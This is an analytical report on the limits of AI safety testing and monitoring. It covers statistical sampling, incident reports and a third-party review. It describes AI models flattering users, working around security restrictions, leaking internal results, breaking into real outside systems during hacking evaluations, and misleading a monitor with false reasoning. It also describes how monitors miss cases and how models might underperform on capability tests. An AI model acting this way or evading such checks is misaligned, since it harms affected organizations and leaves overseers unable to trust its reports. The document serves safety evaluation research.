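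Suppose 90 percent of these failures occur in a risky group that makes up 0.1 percent of traffic, such as conversations where an agent has control of important systems. The failure rate in that group is about 1 in 11,000. A tester who samples 500,000 conversations from it should see about 45 failures, while an ordinary sample of a million conversations would probably contain none. Multiplying 45/500,000 by the group's 0.001 share of traffic gives the correct figure for its contribution to the overall rate, 0.9 failures per 10 million conversations.

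If the tester samples 500,000 conversations from the other 99.9 percent of traffic and sees no failure, the upper bound from the rule of three is still 6 failures per million, or 60 times the true overall rate. Stratified sampling therefore works well for dangers that a tester can locate in advance, but it can't show that the remaining traffic is safe. Grader errors also matter more, since a few false alarms in the large group would outweigh everything found in the small one.

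No weighting can correct for a kind of conversation that doesn't appear in the old traffic. Suppose a new model is the first that can run a company's accounts overnight without supervision. Users didn't ask the old model to do this because it couldn't, so even simulating every past conversation would not show how the new model handles the work. Severe failures may be especially likely in such cases, since a more capable agent can do more damage and its developer has less experience to draw on. The developer would have to either invent suitable tasks before release, which the model might recognize as tests, or closely monitor the first real ones.

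## Incident reports and monitoring: what tests missed

Developers can't forecast a failure that nobody has thought of, so most evidence about such failures comes from incident reports and monitoring. An incident report can prove that a failure is possible and that earlier tests did not prevent it. It can't show how often tests succeed, because flaws that developers fix before release seldom lead to public reports. The same incident could follow tests that catch 99 flaws out of 100 or tests that catch almost none. A report also can't show how many similar failures nobody noticed.

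The main accounts of the following cases come from the companies that built the models. They had the best access to the records, but they also chose what to publish.

### A sycophantic update to ChatGPT

On April 25, 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, one of the models behind ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company had first run automated tests of skills and personality, safety tests, and hands-on trials by expert staff. It had also run an A/B test, which gives a new version to a small number of users to see how they respond.

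The updated GPT‑4o flattered people, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and encouraged impulsive acts. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. Within two days, OpenAI could see the problem from user feedback and internal signals, and it began restoring the previous version on April 28.

None of OpenAI's release tests tracked sycophancy, so a larger sample would not have helped much. The behavior was so common that a few hundred suitable prompts would probably have revealed it. The safety tests that could block a launch mostly covered harm by malicious users. The A/B test measured whether people liked the model, and people often like agreement. OpenAI had also started using thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a training signal, which may have made the model more agreeable.

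This failure was in the model's average behavior, and anyone who used the model could see it. Its quick discovery is therefore little reason to expect that people would find a rare or hidden failure as quickly.

### A model that kept trying

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes an internal model built to work alone for very long periods. OpenAI ran its existing pre-deployment evaluations, then gave the model to staff for limited, monitored use. During that use, the model worked around security restrictions to finish its tasks, and in one case it published results it was supposed to share only inside the company. OpenAI noticed the behavior and paused access.

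The model's persistence helps explain why the tests missed the problem. Earlier models usually stopped when they met a restriction, while this one spent about an hour finding a way around it. If a model has a 1 percent chance of getting past a restriction on each attempt, it has about a 10 percent chance of succeeding at least once in a test that stops after ten attempts, and about a 95 percent chance over 300 attempts in real use.

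Long runs caused other problems too. OpenAI's safety controls mostly judged single actions, but a series of individually acceptable actions could lead to an unacceptable result. Its models also remembered instructions less well in long runs.

The blogger thezvi praised OpenAI for pausing the model but objected that the company had not explained why its earlier system detected the behavior only after the fact, or how the new one would detect behavior that nobody anticipates. He also argued that a model searching for a way around its restrictions is a serious problem even if it finds none. A test that records failed attempts as well as successes could reveal this problem earlier. He added that the known cases were discovered partly because the model openly reported finishing its tasks, so others could have gone unnoticed.

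### Four intrusions during security tests

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had broken out of an isolated test environment and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its own records, as it describes in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026).

Anthropic tested how well its Claude models could hack by having each one look for a piece of information hidden in a fictional company's network. The models were told they had no internet access, but a setup error had left it open. In four incidents, covering seven runs, Claude models gained unauthorized access to real outside systems.

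Anthropic published a longer assessment in September, which shows that the models responded differently to signs that their targets were real:

- Claude Opus 4.7 recognized that its target was a real company but assumed the company was part of the exercise.
- Claude Mythos 5 kept describing the real internet as a simulation.
- An unreleased research model stopped when it realized its target was real, but it usually continued when researchers reran the episode.
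- An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 tried to abandon the task eight times, but another setup error prevented it from doing so.

Anthropic found all four incidents by searching old transcripts. By the end of July it had reached two of the affected organizations, and neither had noticed the intrusion.

Before these incidents, Anthropic's safety audits had never included a security exercise that had no permitted solution and gave mixed signs of whether the setting was real or simulated. The audits also did not adequately cover runs with thousands of steps. The hacking tests produced full transcripts, but Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) says the company generally ran automated reviews on only a sample of evaluation transcripts. A developer that reviews a random tenth of its transcripts has a 90 percent chance of missing an incident confined to one run.

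Experiments on the Mythos 5 transcript suggest why short tests can mislead. Anthropic inserted a reminder about which systems the model was allowed to touch. The model stopped 90 percent of the time when the reminder came immediately before its next action, but only 40 percent of the time when three of its own turns came in between. A single-turn test would have measured only the 90 percent rate.

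Separate copies of Mythos 5, shown the results of its actions one at a time, correctly classified 79 percent of them as coming from real systems. During the incident, Mythos 5 clearly treated new evidence as real in its written reasoning after only about 1 percent of its actions.

These findings changed Anthropic's explanation. In July it had called the incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, because the models seemed to believe they were in a simulation. By September it also blamed recklessness and biased reasoning, and regretted relying so heavily on what Claude said it believed. An early report can therefore describe an incident accurately but misidentify its causes.

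### Warnings that looked like noise

Two of these cases had faint warnings. Before the GPT-4o release, some expert testers thought the model's behavior was slightly off. OpenAI released it anyway because the automated tests and the A/B test looked good, and later called this the wrong decision.

Anthropic trained two versions of Mythos 5, one with early exercises that rewarded the model for accepting that a task was impossible and one without them. The version without the exercises did slightly worse on safety tests, but the difference was within the variation Anthropic had seen between past training runs. Staff found this version much more usable, so Anthropic chose it. The company now believes that leaving out the exercises was a mistake and probably contributed to the model's unusual degree of misalignment.

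Anthropic had seen milder forms of both problems before. An earlier model had searched for other people's login details, and another had found reasons to fix prices in a simulated business. The tests had therefore revealed the type of misbehavior but not how severe it could become.

These warnings are easier to recognize in hindsight. Nobody has published how often a tester's unease or a small drop in a score preceded a release that went well. If this happens often, blocking every release with such a warning would produce mostly false alarms, as screening for a rare problem often does.

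### Three incidents in 141,006 runs

Anthropic's first search covered 141,006 test runs in which the company thought Claude could have reached the internet. Three incidents in that many runs is a rate of about 2 per 100,000, with a 95 percent interval of about 0.4 to 6.

The three incidents involved six runs, or about 4 per 100,000. But four of those runs came from the same exercise and attacked the same company, so they are not independent.

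The choice of denominator affects the rate far more than this uncertainty does. Anthropic later searched about 481 million transcripts, including many with no connection to hacking. An automated first stage picked out 9.2 million that showed signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. The UK AI Security Institute had tested Mythos 5 with internet access deliberately switched on. In nine of the 43 runs, the model took actions beyond the intended scope that affected real people and organizations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

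| Runs in the denominator | Count | Rate per 100,000 |
|---|---|---|
| All transcripts in Anthropic's wider search | 4 incidents in 481 million | 0.0008 |
| Transcripts in that search with signs of internet access | 4 incidents in 9.2 million | 0.04 |
| Runs in Anthropic's first search | 3 incidents in 141,006 | 2 |
| UK institute's runs with internet access | 9 runs in 43 | 21,000 |

The highest rate is about 25 million times the lowest. All four rates correctly describe the runs they cover, though the last counts a broader range of acts. It also comes from only 43 runs, so its 95 percent interval is wide, roughly 10 to 36 percent.

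None of these figures is a rate for ordinary use, because the models had instructions to break into something and ran without the safeguards that block hacking in Anthropic's public models. Anthropic found that those safeguards would have stopped the three incidents it studied in depth. Hacking tests also reward a model for persistence and working around obstacles, and Anthropic calls them unusually likely to produce this kind of behavior.

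To estimate how often a model would misbehave in ordinary use, a developer would need to know how often similar conditions arise there. If they arise in one task in a million and the model misbehaves in 20 percent of those, a billion tasks would include 200 incidents on average. If they arise in one task in a billion, the average is 0.2. Anthropic says it doesn't know how often these conditions occur in use. Ordinary use may also involve dangerous conditions that no hacking test includes.

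### What the first search missed

The interval of 0.4 to 6 per 100,000 accounts for chance but not for incidents that the search missed. To disclose the incidents quickly, Anthropic had used an AI agent to search for the relevant transcripts, and the agent missed a set of runs that also had internet access. Anthropic discovered the omission in August while gathering records for METR, an independent organization that evaluates AI models. The missed set contained the fourth incident, which dated from January.

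The first search therefore found at most three quarters of incidents of this kind. It missed incidents because it left out some relevant records, so reading the other 141,006 transcripts more carefully would not have helped.

The wider search found the four known incidents again and no others of similar severity. This is reassuring, but four cases are too few to show that the search is reliable. A search that detects only half of such incidents would still have about a 6 percent chance of finding all four. At 95 percent confidence, the search's sensitivity could be as low as 47 percent. Even that limit holds only if Anthropic did not use the known incidents to design the search. If it did, finding them again is weaker evidence that the search would detect other kinds of incidents.

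### No alerts at the highest level

Monitoring can provide a better basis than incident reports for estimating how often failures occur, because it also covers uneventful runs. In March 2026 OpenAI described an AI monitor that reviewed 99.9 percent of its staff's work with coding agents. The monitor read the agents' written reasoning as well as their actions, and people reviewed the more serious alerts. Over tens of millions of runs, it raised about 1,000 alerts of moderate severity, many of them from deliberate tests, and none at the highest level.

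The monitor detected moderate misbehavior in fewer than 1 in 10,000 runs. One thousand alerts in 10 million runs would be that rate, but there were more than 10 million runs, and deliberate tests caused many of the alerts.

Zero alerts at the highest level is harder to interpret because the monitor may miss severe cases. If it never misses one, the rule of three gives an upper limit on their rate of about 3 in 10 million runs. If its sensitivity is s, the upper limit after n runs is 3/(n × s), which gives the following limits for 10 million runs.

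| Share of severe cases the monitor catches | Upper limit on severe cases per 10 million runs |
|---|---|
| 100% | 3 |
| 50% | 6 |
| 10% | 30 |
| 1% | 300 |
| 0% | no limit |

OpenAI reported that the monitor flagged everything its employees had independently reported, and more. But employees are most likely to report obvious misbehavior, so this doesn't show how well the monitor detects acts an agent tries to hide. The monitor and the agents may also share blind spots if they are similar models. OpenAI staff have said they run several monitors, including older models, on the same work, which should reduce this risk.

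Anthropic ran one part of its internal monitoring on the transcripts of the three incidents it had studied in depth. This monitor would have caught two of them, but probably not the worst, in which Mythos 5 had written that its environment was simulated. The monitor treated this claim as true and flagged only about 1 percent of the model's actions. When researchers removed the model's written reasoning, the monitor flagged about 50 percent.

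Two out of three is compatible with a true sensitivity anywhere from about 9 to 99 percent. The result for Mythos 5 is more informative because it reveals a cause. A model's reasoning usually helps a monitor, but if that reasoning reaches a false conclusion, it can mislead the monitor too. Running one monitor with access to the reasoning and another without it would guard against this.

Planting known cases of misconduct among real runs gives a better measure of a monitor's sensitivity, as planted flaws do for tests of whole models. If a monitor catches all 50 planted cases, it can be expected to catch at least 94 percent of similar cases, at 95 percent confidence. But the most worrying misconduct may be a kind that nobody knows how to imitate, and so can't be planted.

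A clean monitoring record also applies only to the models and uses that were monitored. Four months after the March report, OpenAI disclosed the long-running model's behavior and the Hugging Face intrusion. The intrusion happened during a test, not ordinary coding work, so it doesn't show that the monitor had missed anything. But the earlier count of zero didn't predict what newer models would do in other settings.

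### Turning incidents into new tests

After an incident, a developer can recreate the conditions and test later models under them. OpenAI did this with the failures of its long-running model. It reports that improving the model's results on the new tests led to safer behavior in actual use, which is the kind of evidence needed to validate a test. But it published no figures, and it added monitoring and gave users more control over long runs around the same time, so outsiders can't tell how well the tests predict behavior.

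OpenAI also replayed some of the situations in which the model had misbehaved, this time with the new safeguards. The safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehavior than before, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be of low severity. It then restored limited access and, several weeks later, had seen no serious cases of the model getting around the safeguards. Because the replay used known situations, it was a better test of whether OpenAI had fixed old problems than of whether it would catch new ones.

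Anthropic added three kinds of scenario to its standard tests before release. One is a simulated hacking exercise with no permitted solution. In another, the model can't finish an ordinary coding task without testing or crossing the boundary of its environment. The table shows how often each model took a severely harmful action in the hacking exercise and how often it tried to cross the boundary in the coding task.

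| Model | Severe harm in hacking exercise | Tried to cross boundary in coding task |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | 21% | 56% |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 27% | 70% |
| Opus 4.7 | 22% | 48% |
| Opus 4.8 | 39% | 35% |
| Mythos 5 | 82% | 59% |
| Sonnet 5 | 12% | 26% |
| Opus 5 | 31% | 15% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0% |

Mythos 5, the model in the worst incident, was by far the most dangerous in the hacking exercise. But Anthropic designed the exercise after that incident, so this result was not a prediction.

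The models also rank differently in the two scenarios. The correlation between the two columns is only 0.22 across the eight models, and it becomes negative without Mythos 5. With so few models, the true correlation could be much higher or lower. Still, Mythos 5.1 never tried to cross the boundary in the coding tasks but did severe harm in a third of the hacking exercises.

The third scenario recreated parts of the Hugging Face intrusion in simplified form. None of these eight models carried out the attack, but a version of Opus 4.8 that Anthropic had deliberately trained to cheat did so in 38 percent of runs. This shows that the test can detect at least one kind of dangerous model, which makes the eight models' results more informative.

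The percentages can't serve as forecasts of behavior in use, because an automated tester was trying to make the models misbehave, and every model that did severe harm in the hacking exercise had first concluded, correctly, that at least part of the situation was fake. Developers still can't dismiss the results, because Mythos 5 had wrongly reached the same conclusion on the real internet. Nobody knows how often the newer models would make that mistake.

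Tests built from incidents also always come after the failures they are based on, and training a model to pass them has the same drawback as training against any other test. A fairer check would be to build tests from older incidents and see whether they identify the models involved in later ones.

### METR's review

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) considers whether misaligned models could cause a catastrophe. It argues that known forms of misalignment are likely to do little harm, that a severe hidden flaw affecting a model's behavior in all situations is very unlikely, and that the expected harm from severe flaws limited to particular situations is low. It also acknowledges that these limited flaws may be harder to find and more harmful than Anthropic expects, and that models may recognize tests more often than Anthropic believes.

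METR published its assessment of this argument in October, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers' best guess was also that the risk of catastrophe was low as of July 2026, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, rather than because Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training were good enough. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version made them think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

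This is expert judgment, not a measurement. Jurkovic and colleagues describe the review as relatively lightweight and based only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted it, though METR says that the company redacted nothing and that the conclusions did not change before publication. A separate METR investigation of the four intrusions gives its researchers much wider access, including to transcripts and staff.

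The review judged the risk to be low mainly on the grounds that the model couldn't carry out a catastrophic act. This argument doesn't require predicting rare behavior, because how often a model would try doesn't matter if it can't succeed. But it depends on capability tests that show the most a model can do, and a model could make those tests misleading by deliberately underperforming. The argument also gets weaker as models become more capable, even if their measured rate of misbehavior stays the same.
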